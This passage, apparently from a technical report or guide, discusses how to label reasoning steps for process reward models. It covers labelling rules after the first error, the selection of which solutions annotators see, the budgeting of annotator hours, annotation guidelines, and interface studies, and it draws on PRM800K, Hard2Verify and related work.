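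Some label sets record the type of error as well. Both puzzle studies start with whether the premise and the conclusion are right:

| Premise | Conclusion | Grid-puzzle label | Phantom Recall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | RR | logically sound step |
| right | wrong | RW | deductive failure |
| wrong | right | WR | fortuitous correctness |
| wrong | wrong | WW | compounded failure |
| any | none | NC | declarative statement |

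A second label gives the cause of the error. In the grid puzzles, a wrong premise might be an invented clue, a false assumption or an earlier wrong conclusion. A wrong conclusion might come from a wrong premise, a failure to rule out the right options, or some other fault in the reasoning. Tyagi and colleagues built this list by reading solutions in batches of 30 and adding categories as new kinds of error appeared. They stopped after 150 solutions, when no new kinds were appearing. The final list has nine causes, six for premises and three for conclusions.

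The two studies differ on what makes a conclusion right. Tyagi and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong only if it contradicted the puzzle's official solution, so a lucky guess counted as right. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues asked whether the conclusion followed from the premise. Their version for language models requires the model to assume that the premise is true before judging the conclusion. Step 8 of the class-average solution passes that test because 80·(20 + 1) does equal 80·21, so it would be labelled "fortuitous correctness" even though the sum is wrong for this class. The category was meant for cases like the face masks, where a false premise happens to lead to a true answer. Separate labels for "true" and "follows from its premises" would avoid the confusion.

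Detailed categories are also hard to apply consistently. In Tyagi and colleagues' examples, a sentence that repeats a clue is labelled RR in one solution and NC in another. Mukherjee and colleagues started with separate labels for mathematical and logical errors, but merged them for scoring because models often confused the two. Labelling error types is worth the extra work if someone will use the labels, for instance to decide what a model should be trained on next. They aren't necessary for training a reward model that predicts only whether a step is correct.

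An annotator can also write a correction, such as "80·20 + 90·8 + 100·2 = 2520" for step 7. Unlike a label, a correction gives the model something to imitate, but the annotator must be able to solve the problem. Tyagi and colleagues told their annotators that they didn't have to solve the puzzle or fix any mistakes.

Lightman and colleagues let annotators correct solutions in the first phase of their data collection. Annotators judged several candidates for the next step and could write their own if all were negative. The solution then continued from an acceptable step. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, or had so many negative steps that they needed constant human help. In the second phase, annotators labelled complete solutions written in advance. The first phase supplied only about 5% of the labels in PRM800K.

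### What to do after the first error

In the second phase, Lightman and colleagues had annotators stop at the first negative step to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, process and outcome supervision give the same information. For an incorrect one, both show that there is a mistake, and process supervision adds only its location. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage. Stopping also kept the amount of work for annotators similar under both methods, at least where no program can check the answer.

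Uesato and colleagues labeled the step with the first major mistake and every step after it as incorrect, because each label records whether the whole solution up to that step is correct.

Mukherjee and colleagues judge whether each step follows from its own premises. A step can be correct, contain a new error, or inherit an error by reasoning correctly from a wrong premise.

Yang and colleagues label a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a new approach without mistakes.

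The table applies the four rules to the class-average solution.

| Steps | Stop at the first error | All later steps wrong | Judge on own premises | Allow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6: method, correct sum, plan to simplify | right | right | right | right |
| 7: false rewriting | wrong | wrong | new error | wrong |
| 8, 10, 11, 13, 14: work based on the false sum | no label | wrong | inherited error | wrong |
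| 9, 12: remarks about calculators | no label | wrong | right | wrong |
| Share of labelled steps that are right | 6 of 7 (86%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

An examiner might count a step as right if its only error is inherited from an earlier step, which would raise the 57% to 93%. The two rules that give 43% agree because this solution never recovers from its error. Yang and colleagues told their judge to mark any step after an error as wrong unless it makes a correction or introduces a new idea, so even the remarks about calculators would be marked wrong.

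The runners' solution recovers from its mistake in step 5. Steps 6 and 7 rank Carla second. Step 8 begins "Wait, let's recheck" but divides Briana's time by her distance, gets 0.625 again and concludes that the calculations are correct. Step 9 identifies the mistake, and steps 10 and 11 give the right answer, Briana. If annotators stop at the first error, they label five steps and mark four of them right. If they mark every step after the first error wrong, four of the 11 steps are right. If they allow for recovery, seven of the 11 are right. Judging each step on its own premises also gives seven right steps, and divides the other four into two new errors (steps 5 and 8) and two inherited ones (steps 6 and 7).

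PRM800K shows the same effect on a large scale. In the first phase, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly, but 58.6% of labelled steps were correct. In the second phase, 13.2% of solutions ended correctly, but 74.1% of labelled steps were correct. The first phase included many rejected candidates for steps in solutions that ended correctly. In the second, a wrong solution could contribute only one negative label, however many incorrect steps followed. The share of correct steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule for which steps were labelled.

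### Testing the rule that allows recovery

Yang and colleagues first tested whether existing reward models could handle corrected mistakes. They collected solutions with correct final answers, some without errors and others with an error that the model later fixed. The best of three open-source PRMs accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. The worst accepted 79% and 27%.

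They then had a language model label solutions under their rule and trained a PRM on about 1.7 million labelled samples. When people with university degrees checked the labels on a test set, they accepted 96.3% of those from OpenAI's o1 model but only 66.8% of those from GPT-4o, so the rule evidently needs a labeller that can follow the mathematics.

The new PRM picked a correct answer for 81.6% of 500 MATH problems when choosing among 64 solutions to each, compared with 77.8% for the best competing PRM. This doesn't show that the rule caused the difference, because the competing PRMs were trained on different solutions, many of them much shorter.

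A better test compared three sets of training labels. The first used the new rule on every step. The second used the same solutions but dropped everything after the first error. The third also stopped at the first error, but added more solutions until the number of labels matched the first set. These are the results on the MATH problems:

| Training labels | Best of 8 | Best of 16 | Best of 32 | Best of 64 |
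|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps, recovery allowed | 78.6% | 77.6% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| Up to the first error, same solutions | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Up to the first error, more solutions | 77.0% | 78.8% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The new rule was 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points ahead when the solutions were the same, but it had no clear advantage when the number of labels was the same. It probably helped mainly by producing more labels from each solution. On AIME, where long solutions with corrections are more common, the new rule got seven answers right with 64 solutions per problem, compared with five for the larger first-error set, but there were only 30 problems.

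Even this comparison doesn't test the rule well. Yang and colleagues ranked the solutions by the score of the last step alone. Under their labelling instructions, the last step is right if its answer matches the known one and wrong otherwise, so that score mostly predicts the outcome. The rule should matter more for judging the middle steps. On those, the new PRM had an F1 score (which combines missed steps and false alarms) of 0.83, against 0.77 for the next best, but the three-way comparison didn't include that measure.

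### How much information a label can carry

A right-or-wrong label on a whole solution has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. A label that marks the first error in an n-step solution has n + 1 possible values, one for each step and one for no error, so it carries at most log2(n + 1) bits, which is about 3.5 bits for 10 steps.

A label carries this maximum only if all its possible values are equally likely. Suppose instead that each of the 10 steps has a 3% chance of being wrong if all earlier steps are correct. About 74% of solutions then have no errors. A right-or-wrong label carries 0.83 bits on average, and the location of the first error carries 1.7 bits, about twice as much.

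The advantage is greater for a solution already known to be wrong. Another "wrong" label would add no information, while the location of the first error can add up to log2(10), or about 3.3 bits. Most solutions in PRM800K were of this kind, which helps explain why they were so useful to Lightman and colleagues.

Marking all steps after the first error as wrong adds no information, because a program can fill in those labels. Labels add information if they can mark a later step as right when the solution recovers. If a 10-step solution has at most one unbroken run of wrong steps, there are 55 possible combinations of first and last wrong step, plus the case with no errors, so the labels carry at most 5.8 bits. If each step could be right or wrong independently of the others, the limit would be 10 bits.

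These figures hold only if the labels are correct. If annotators often disagree about where the first error is, as they did in the physics study, a location label is worth much less than its theoretical maximum.

### Matching the rule to the use

Labeling steps only up to the first error takes the least work. It suits short solutions in which each step depends on the previous ones, and proofs, where one invalid step invalidates the argument. But the labels, like those in PRM800K, include no examples of recovering from an error.

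Marking every step after the first mistake as wrong takes the annotator no extra work, and it suits a reward model that has to predict whether a solution is still free of errors. It is a bad choice for long reasoning with backtracking. In the runners' solution, the annotator would have to mark the correction in step 9 and the correct final answer as wrong, so a model trained on these labels could learn that correcting a mistake brings no reward.

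Yang and colleagues' rule fits such reasoning better, but the annotator has to read to the end and keep track of which mistakes still affect the solution. The annotator cannot rely on phrases such as "let's recheck" for this, as step 8 of the runners' solution shows. The rule also does not settle some cases, such as a step that corrects one mistake while another remains.

Judging each step on its own premises takes the most work, because the annotator also has to know what each step depends on. It suits tutoring and diagnosing a model's weaknesses, where an error and the wrong steps that follow from it should count as one mistake. For training a reward model, inherited errors need their own label. Otherwise, the line that gives the class average as 83.33 would be labeled correct.

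Labeling both new errors and the links between steps takes extra work, but it leaves the most options for using the labels later. A program can use them to find the first error, mark everything after it as wrong, or identify the steps that no longer depend on a mistake. Labels that stop at the first error can't be expanded into this fuller set unless someone reads the output again. For long reasoning, a reasonable compromise is to have a language model propose the links while people judge whether each step introduces a new error and check some of the links.

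## Choosing which outputs people label

A model can write solutions much faster than people can label them, so developers have to choose which ones annotators see. The simplest method is uniform sampling, which gives every solution the same chance of being selected. In active learning, developers use a model's current predictions to pick the examples whose labels should improve it most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists several versions, including uncertainty sampling, which picks examples where the model's predictions are uncertain, and query-by-committee, which picks examples where several models' predictions differ.

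### Why a uniform sample wastes effort

The generator solved the class-average problem in 93.5% of its attempts. Of 1,000 random attempts, about 65 would have a wrong answer, so annotators would spend most of their time confirming correct solutions. Some of the wrong solutions would contain errors so obvious that the reward model already gives those solutions low scores.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports how rare errors were in a set of 565,096 solutions to problems with images. Only 3.57% of the steps were labelled wrong, and 7.67% of the solutions contained both steps labelled right and steps labelled wrong. If errors were that rare in a human-labelled set, each step label would carry about 0.22 bits of information on average, out of a maximum of one. The true share of wrong steps is probably higher, because a program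 made the labels and marked a step right if at least one of 16 attempts to continue from it reached the right answer.

### Convincing wrong answers

Lightman and colleagues collected the convincing wrong answers in PRM800K in ten rounds, each of which went roughly as follows:

1. The generator writes N solutions to each problem.
2. A program checks the final answers and picks out the wrong ones.
3. The current PRM scores these solutions and ranks them.
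4. Annotators label the highest-ranked solutions, up to the first wrong step.
5. The researchers retrain the PRM on all the labels so far.

The PRM's score for a solution is the product of its step scores, each of which is the estimated probability that the step is right. If the PRM gave all 14 steps of the class-average solution 0.99, including the false rewriting, the solution would score 0.99^14, or 0.87, and rank near the top. If the PRM had detected the error and given that step 0.05, the solution would score 0.04, and annotators would probably never see it. When a solution with a wrong answer scores high, the PRM has scored at least one step too high, and labeling that step should correct the PRM.

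Lightman and colleagues tried selecting the top K solutions for each problem and, separately, the top K across the whole dataset. Selecting across the dataset finds the most convincing errors overall, but it can fill the queue with many solutions to a few problems.

### The 2.6-fold gain

Lightman and colleagues measured the benefit of selection on small models, again with their large PRM in place of the annotators. They trained a small selector model on one solution per problem, then had it score 1,000 more for each problem. Of the solutions they chose for each problem, 80% were the wrong ones the selector scored as most convincing, and the other 20% were the most convincing of those left, whether right or wrong. The large PRM labelled the chosen solutions, and the researchers trained new reward models on those labels.

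Lightman and colleagues compared the trend lines with and without selection and estimated that selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. At that rate, 10,000 selected solutions would be as useful as about 26,000 random ones. The advantage seemed to shrink at the largest size, 200 solutions per problem. The researchers suspect that taking a fifth of the available solutions left too little variety.

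The estimate may not hold for human labellers. The large PRM takes as long to label a subtle error as an obvious one, while a person may need more time for the subtle one or miss it. The large PRM was also trained on solutions chosen in much the same way, so it may have been unusually good at labelling them.

The experiment also didn't test the full ten-round procedure. When Lightman and colleagues retrained the small selector between rounds, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but had no concrete evidence that it would. The 2.6-fold figure therefore supports choosing convincing wrong answers once, with a fixed selector.

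### The cost in balance

Because of this selection, only 13.2% of PRM800K's second-phase solutions reached the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the first phase. An ORM trained on the second-phase solutions could achieve 86.8% accuracy by labeling every solution wrong. It could also learn to associate polished work with wrong answers, because the selection had picked polished solutions with wrong answers. A PRM is less affected, because a wrong solution still contains correct steps before its first error.

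The filter also passes over solutions like the face-mask example, which have a right answer but a false step.

Uesato and colleagues kept more variety by selecting problems instead of solutions. Annotators labelled three random solutions to each problem that the majority vote got wrong, which gave a mix of right and wrong answers. This method needs no reward model, but some of the random solutions will contain obvious errors.

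Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, set the ratio of wrong to right answers in advance. For each of four tasks, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, they gave annotators 255 solutions with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. They wanted to find many mistakes within their budget, but also to include right answers with faulty reasoning and correct steps near the end of a solution. Solutions with wrong answers provide few of these late correct steps when annotators stop at the first error.

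The mistake counts show why the 45 solutions with right answers were worth including. In the logical deduction task, annotators found mistakes in 294 of the 300 solutions, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came with faulty reasoning. In multi-step arithmetic, they found mistakes in only 238, so at least 17 solutions with wrong answers had no marked mistake. A wrong answer is therefore good evidence of an error in the steps but doesn't prove there is one.

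Skewed sets also make weak checkers look good. In Tyen and colleagues' set, 85% of the answers were wrong and 15% were right, so a checker that labels every answer "incorrect" gets an F1 score of 78, higher than several of the language models they tested. They therefore reported results for right and wrong answers separately.

### Why selected cases can't give an error rate

In the second phase of PRM800K, 86.8% of the answers were wrong. This share reflects how answers were selected for labeling, and readers can infer almost nothing from it about how often the generator fails. Selection also distorts the share of wrong steps, the mix of error types and even the apparent skill of the annotators.

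Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed very well on the first wrong step in the selected training set, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.915. Their kappa was only 0.34 when they judged whether the reasoning was correct in solutions with right answers. The two tasks differ, and the first figure is slightly too high because the researchers had already removed annotators who often disagreed with others on the same problems. But Uesato and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the solutions, because mistakes are often clear when the answer is wrong but can be subtle when it is right.

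Researchers can select which solutions people label and still use the labels for measurement if every solution has a known chance of being labelled. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a rule that gives each item its own probability of going to a person. Researchers can then weight each label by one divided by that probability.

Suppose a pool has 2,000 doubtful solutions and 8,000 others, and annotators label half of the doubtful ones and 5% of the rest. They find errors in 600 of the 1,000 doubtful solutions they label and 20 of the 400 others. The raw error rate is 620 out of 1,400, or 44%. Each labeled doubtful solution represents 2 in the pool, and each of the others represents 20, so the weighted estimate is 600·2 + 20·20 = 1,600 solutions with errors out of 10,000, or 16%.

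Weighting can't correct for a set made only of top-ranked solutions, because solutions below the cutoff had no chance of selection. Very small selection probabilities also make the estimate unstable, since each error found among the 8,000 other solutions counts 20 times.

### Selecting without a known answer

Searching for convincing wrong answers requires a known answer, which a proof or an essay doesn't have. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose what to label. Its method, ActPRM, attaches many small prediction heads to one shared model, and each head estimates the probability that a step is right.

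ActPRM counts a step as uncertain if its average estimate is between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the standard deviation across the heads is above 0.005. A step with an average of 0.6 is therefore uncertain even if all the heads agree, and a step with an average of 0.97 is uncertain if they disagree enough. ActPRM sends a solution for labelling if any step up to the first predicted error is uncertain. Later steps don't affect this choice because Duan and colleagues label only up to the first error.

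Duan and colleagues tested this on 100,000 solutions, using the language model QwQ-32B as the labeller. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error, the PRM reached an F1 of 0.673 with half of the labels. That was about the same as training on all of them and 3.3% above random selection with the same number of labels. With 62.5% of the labels, it reached 0.680. The team chose the two thresholds from 12 combinations by comparing scores on the same benchmark, so these figures are probably slightly inflated, though most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

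In a larger run, ActPRM selected 563,030 of 1,061,763 solutions, which saved 47% of the labelling. Duan and colleagues then compared training the same PRM on 256,000 of the selected solutions with training it on 256,000 random ones from the full pool. The selected solutions gave consistently better results.

ActPRM can miss errors that its model is confident about. If every head gives a false step a 0.99 probability of being correct, the step looks certain, and the solution may never reach a labeller. Lightman and colleagues' rule selects for such cases by picking solutions that the model rates highly but that reach a wrong answer. Where a program can check answers, labellers should therefore see these convincing wrong solutions first, and elsewhere they should see the solutions the model is most uncertain about.

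Labelling the most uncertain outputs first can also bring only a small gain. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark on failures in systems where people, AI and controllers work together, tested this with a simple classifier that had to identify where and how each failure arose. The classifier needed 300 labelled records when the researchers chose the most uncertain ones and 400 when they chose at random, a 25% reduction that they call modest.

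Li and colleagues looked at which solutions are useful once labels exist. They score each solution as

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) · R

where p is the share of steps labelled right, and R is the average success rate of further attempts from those steps. A solution with equal numbers of right and wrong steps scores 0.30·R, while one with only right steps scores 0.05·R. The score therefore favours mixed solutions whose "right" labels are trustworthy.

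Training on the top 10% gave an F1 of 65.5 on a human-labelled test, compared with 62.9 for a random 10% and 65.1 for the full set. A second model needed 25% to match its full-set result. This saves training time but no annotation, because the formula needs the labels to choose the solutions. The results do suggest that the solutions with the lowest success rates are not necessarily the best to label. When Li and colleagues trained a reward model on the quarter with the lowest success rates, it did worse than with a quarter chosen for mixed labels, even though the lowest-success quarter had a slightly higher share of wrong steps.

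Developers can also make hard cases instead of searching for them. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator receives a reward of +1 for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the PRM rejects and −1 for a correct step. A program checks whether the step is right by comparing it with a reference solution. The generator may learn to make errors that real solutions rarely contain.

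### Working out a budget

Research on active learning usually treats the cost of a label as fixed, according to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), while the real limit is the experts' time. A budget should therefore start from hours. The number of usable solutions is

N = 60·H·(1 − w) / (m·s·(1 + d))

where H is the hours available, m the minutes per step, s the average number of steps read per solution, d the share of solutions that a second annotator also labels, and w the share of work later discarded.

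Suppose a team has 400 hours for labeling and each step takes 1.5 minutes, an assumption that a short pilot should replace. Lightman and colleagues' training set had about 10.7 step labels per solution and Uesato and colleagues' had about 6.3, so this example uses eight. Labeling one solution then takes 12 minutes, or an average of 14.4 if annotators label 20% of solutions twice, as in Uesato and colleagues' study. At 14.4 minutes each, the team can label about 1,667 solutions in 400 hours. Lightman and colleagues collected 101,599 solutions but trained on about 75,000, partly because they removed quality checks and unfinished tasks. With a similar loss of 25%, the team would have 1,250 solutions to train on, or 625 if each step takes three minutes.

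Some of the 1,250 should be a random sample kept for measurement. The table gives the approximate 95% margin around the estimated error rate, assuming that 20% of the model's solutions contain an error.

| Random sample | Left for selected cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,150 | ±7.8 points |
| 250 | 1,000 | ±5.0 points |
| 500 | 750 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 250 | ±2.5 points |

A random sample of 250 is a sensible start, since doubling it would remove a quarter of the selected cases and narrow the margin of error by only 1.5 points. But only about 50 of the 250 solutions would contain errors. With so few, an estimate of how often the reward model misses an error would have a margin of about ±13 points if the true rate is 30%. A team that mainly wants to evaluate a reward model should therefore use a larger random sample.

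For the other 1,000, the 80/20 mix from Lightman and colleagues' small-scale test is a reasonable default: 800 convincing wrong answers and 200 of the most convincing solutions that remain. Whether this beats labeling 1,000 more random solutions depends on how long the selected ones take to label. If they take 50% longer, the team can label only 667 in the same hours. At a 2.6-fold gain, those 667 are as useful as about 1,730 random solutions. At the gain in *TRACE*, they are as useful as only about 890, so the team would have done better with 1,000 random ones.

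The random sample should come from the current model's unfiltered outputs and stay out of the training data. Annotators should get the random and selected solutions in one shuffled queue, because they may search harder for errors in a batch they know consists of likely failures.

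## Annotators, instructions and the working interface

The budget above assumed 1.5 minutes per step. The actual time can range from a few seconds to more than 15 minutes, depending on the material, the annotators and how the developers organise the work. PRM800K is a useful first case because OpenAI had to reorganise the work partway through.

### Why the first phase of PRM800K stalled

In the first phase, Lightman and colleagues had annotators rate several candidates for each step as the model wrote the solution. The model then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive.

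This procedure yields several labels for the same point in a solution, but the alternative steps often repeated each other, so many of the extra labels added little. If the model offered nothing better than a neutral step, such as a remark that a calculator would help, the solution continued from that step. A solution could therefore stay correct for a long time without making progress.

In the second phase, annotators read finished solutions and stopped at the first negative step, which reduced the number of steps they had to label. In one published example, the problem was to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. The model's 16-step solution gave 320,000. The first two steps only describe a plan, and the annotator rated both neutral. The third step incorrectly sets 200,000 equal to 2^5·10^4, which is 320,000. The annotator rated it negative, so the remaining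 13 steps needed no labels.

The annotator rated four alternatives to the wrong step, three as neutral and one as negative. OpenAI had kept this part of the old procedure, but only for the step where the error occurred. The whole task took 4 minutes and 38 seconds, or about 40 seconds per rating.

In exchange for a simpler task, annotators lost the ability to rescue a solution by choosing or writing a better step, so the labels cover only what the model writes unaided. This is probably an advantage for a reward model, which will have to judge unaided solutions. Lightman and colleagues don't report labels per hour for either phase, and in the second phase they also began selecting convincing wrong answers. Their account is good evidence that the first procedure was tedious, but it can't show how much the simpler task improved the labels.

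### Instructions for doubtful steps

The three ratings in the published instructions for the second phase are "Great", "Okay" and "Bad". A Great step must be correct, easy to verify, appropriate at that point in the solution, and something a smart person might reasonably try. It can lead in the wrong direction, as long as the dead end isn't obvious, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from failed attempts.

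"Easy to verify" means that checking the step takes no more than about 30 seconds, or somewhat longer for an annotator who is rusty in that area of mathematics. Annotators can use a calculator or look up a theorem with a quick search. If they feel they need pencil and paper, the step is Bad because the model hasn't explained it well enough. These rules limit the time spent on each label but make the label depend partly on how fast the annotator is.

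The line between Great and Okay depends on the annotator's patience. Suppose a model is finding the last digit of 2^10000 by working out 2^1, 2^2, 2^3 and so on. The first steps are Great because their last digits reveal a pattern. Later steps are only Okay because they delay the observation that the digits repeat. The instructions place the change somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10, so two careful annotators can label the 2^8 step differently without breaking a rule. This did little harm in PRM800K, where the best way of scoring solutions counted neutral (Okay) steps as positive.

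Omissions are harder to label because no line contains the mistake. The instructions give the example of solving x² + x = 0. The solution rewrites the equation as x(x + 1) = 0, states that if x is not 0 then x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. Every line before the answer is true, but the solution omits the case x = 0. Annotators have to mark the answer line Bad, so the label shows where the omission became final.

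Annotators could also mark a step as unsure, report a faulty problem, or give up on one that was taking too long. Without these options, they would have to guess, and nobody could later tell the guesses from the other labels. INSAIT's *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide for people who grade models' solutions to mathematics problems, describes a checkbox for uncertainty that requires an explanation. Graders can tick it when a solution has a borderline mistake but probably still deserves full marks, though not when they haven't read the whole solution. The explanation lets a reviewer see whether the doubt comes from the solution or from the grading rules.

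### Labelling olympiad proofs

A 30-second limit would rule out many steps of an olympiad proof. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected step labels on such proofs to test verifiers, models that check other models' work.

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent mathematical olympiads and other competitions, leaving out any that needed a picture. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, without web search or code, and divided it into steps as they wrote. The researchers then removed faulty outputs and solutions with only a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

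The 52 annotators came from Turing, a company that supplies expert data, and 35 of them had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The project began with a pilot in several rounds, in which the researchers labelled three solutions themselves, reviewed samples with the annotators, and revised the guidelines in response to the annotators' comments. The annotators then worked in batches, which the researchers spot-checked. After the initial annotation, each solution went through three rounds of review.

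A solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review on average, and the longest took up to four hours. Grading and reviewing 200 solutions therefore takes about 510 hours, or 16 minutes per step, and review makes up about two-fifths of that time. At this rate, the 400 hours in the earlier budget would cover about 157 solutions instead of 1,667.

Annotators marked a step wrong if it contained an error or depended on one, even if its own logic was sound. Under this rule, they marked 1,080 steps (58%) right. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right from beginning to end. A solution that goes wrong halfway through and never recovers can still have half its steps right. All three models tended to make their first mistake after a few steps. The models date from 2025, so these rates no longer describe the leading systems.

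*Hard2Verify* requires annotators to do much of the checking that PRM800K's annotators could refuse to do. If a step cites a theorem, the annotator checks that its conditions hold and that the model applied it correctly. If the model claims that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotator works out whether the argument applies to that case. A correct step that leaves this much unexplained can be labelled correct in *Hard2Verify*, but would be labelled Bad in PRM800K.

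The two projects handle omissions in nearly the same way. If a whole proof misses a case, *Hard2Verify*'s annotators mark its last step wrong. If only an intermediate result misses a case, they mark as wrong the step that states the result and everything that depends on it.

Projects also differ in how they treat minor errors. Pandit and colleagues had annotators record every error, while INSAIT doesn't count typos and small oversights as errors. Strict marking suits tests of whether verifiers notice errors, but if the aim is to judge whether the model essentially solved the problem, lenient marking is suitable. The two projects' error rates can't be compared without allowing for this difference.

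Even this much care leaves some doubt about the labels. Pandit and colleagues describe the reviews as agreement checks but don't report how often annotators agreed before the reviewers settled their differences. Annotators could also use language models as aids, and a mistake they accepted from one could end up in the labels that verifiers have to match.

### Showing annotators the answer

Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave theirs only the correct final answer, and Pandit and colleagues gave theirs the competitions' official solutions.

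Seeing the final answer can help annotators notice their own misunderstandings. If they think a solution went wrong at its fourth step but it reaches the correct answer, they have a reason to look again. Almost nine in ten solutions in PRM800K's second phase had a wrong answer, so annotators usually knew there was an error before they read the first line. Knowing this may keep them looking for a subtle mistake, but it can also lead them to blame a harmless detour, such as the plan to simplify the sum in the class-average solution. A correct final answer makes it easier to excuse a sentence like "there are 2 days in a day".

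A full reference solution saves more work, because annotators can compare intermediate results without solving the problem themselves. Lightman and colleagues withheld it to avoid biasing annotators towards one path. In the class average problem, for example, the reference might add up all the scores to get 2520 and divide by 30. Another solution might start from 80, add up the extra points (8·10 + 2·20 = 120), and share them among the 30 students to get 80 + 4 = 84. The second method is valid and quicker, but an annotator who looks for 2520 won't find it.

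A proof has no separate final answer, so annotators can be shown either an official solution or no reference at all. Without the official solution, checking an olympiad proof would probably take much longer than 90 minutes. Pandit and colleagues remind annotators in their guidelines that the official solution is only one valid approach. None of the three projects compared labels made with and without a reference, so it is unknown whether the reminder works. References can also contain errors, and an annotator who trusts a bad one may mark correct steps as wrong. In the physics study, 16 of the 99 official answers contained errors.

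*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) describes a design that could measure this bias. Participants judged some answers on their own and others with a justification, in mixed order. The researchers aimed to have at least three people judge each mathematics item in each form, and nobody saw the same item in both. The same design would work with a reference solution in place of the justification, if experts had already determined the correct step labels. It should include valid solutions that differ from the reference, because the bias would affect those. In the meantime, a simple precaution is to have annotators record the first error before they open the reference, and to keep both this label and any revision.

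### When untrained annotators are enough

Tyen and colleagues had annotators with no expertise in the subject work from written guidelines. At least three annotators labelled each solution up to its first mistake, and the researchers used the majority label. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.979 for sorting words to 0.998 for tracking shuffled objects.

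One of the sorting solutions shows why agreement was so high. The model has to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. In its fourth step, it compares "phone" with "ponderosa" correctly, then writes a combined list that leaves out "hypochlorite". Anyone who compares that list with the original can see the mistake. Solution length evidently didn't matter much, since the sorting solutions averaged almost 12 steps, more than the olympiad proofs.

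Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes would be unambiguous and annotators would need no expertise to find them. The high agreement is therefore due at least as much to the tasks as to the annotators. In the physics study, which used much harder material, annotators often disagreed about the first wrong step.

The olympiad proofs contain errors that an untrained reader, who wouldn't know what had to be proved, would have little chance of finding. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input. An annotator pointed out that two expressions can be equal at one point without being the same polynomial, so the model couldn't assume that their coefficients matched. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out. An open-weight model that Pandit and colleagues tested as a verifier accepted both steps.

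A simple way to choose annotators is to ask what they need to recognise an error. Untrained people should be enough if they can find it by comparing a step with the question or with earlier lines, as in the sorting task. The work needs specialists if annotators have to know when a theorem applies or notice that a case is missing. A project with both kinds of material could send only the second kind to specialists, but someone has to sort it first, and that person could easily overlook a missing case too. Developers can check whether annotators are good enough with gold questions, whose correct labels the developers already know.

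### Experiments with the interface

People can also miss errors in material they understand well. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested university students on GSM8K solutions of four to seven steps. The students had all taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, but those who read the solutions as ordinary text failed to identify the wrong step about a third of the time.

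Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. The baseline was plain text. The other three showed the problem and a short summary of its numbers beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour, and had buttons for moving through the steps. One kept the solution as text, another presented it as lines of simplified code, and the third showed it as a graph with arrows from each quantity to the results that used it. The researchers excluded four people with implausible completion times, leaving 125 participants who each judged ten solutions.

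| Format | Right or wrong judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text at both tasks. The three did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, so the study doesn't establish that the graph is the best of them. No two formats differed significantly in time.

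The accuracy column is hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. The better scores could therefore come partly from students being more suspicious. The rate for identifying the wrong step is more informative, because being suspicious isn't enough to locate the error. This rate also had the larger gain, 19 percentage points between plain text and the graph.

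Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, for identifying the step and for time. Three different measures are very unlikely to give identical values, so some of these were probably copied by accident. The separate comparisons with plain text have their own values and don't depend on the overall test.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) seems to contradict this. Its 50 participants evaluated reasoning in six formats, including a bare answer, an ordinary reasoning chain, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. Participants preferred the plans and subproblems but were better at finding and locating errors in the simpler chains. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms on correct reasoning, and they reported high trust but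 little willingness to check.

Zhou and colleagues changed how the same reasoning was displayed, whereas Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem six times, with a different prompting method for each format, so the text itself differed. A plan adds sentences that the reader has to compare with the steps that follow, while a coloured number only makes an existing comparison easier. Both results are therefore consistent with a recommendation to leave the model's reasoning as it is and make the problem and earlier values easy to see.

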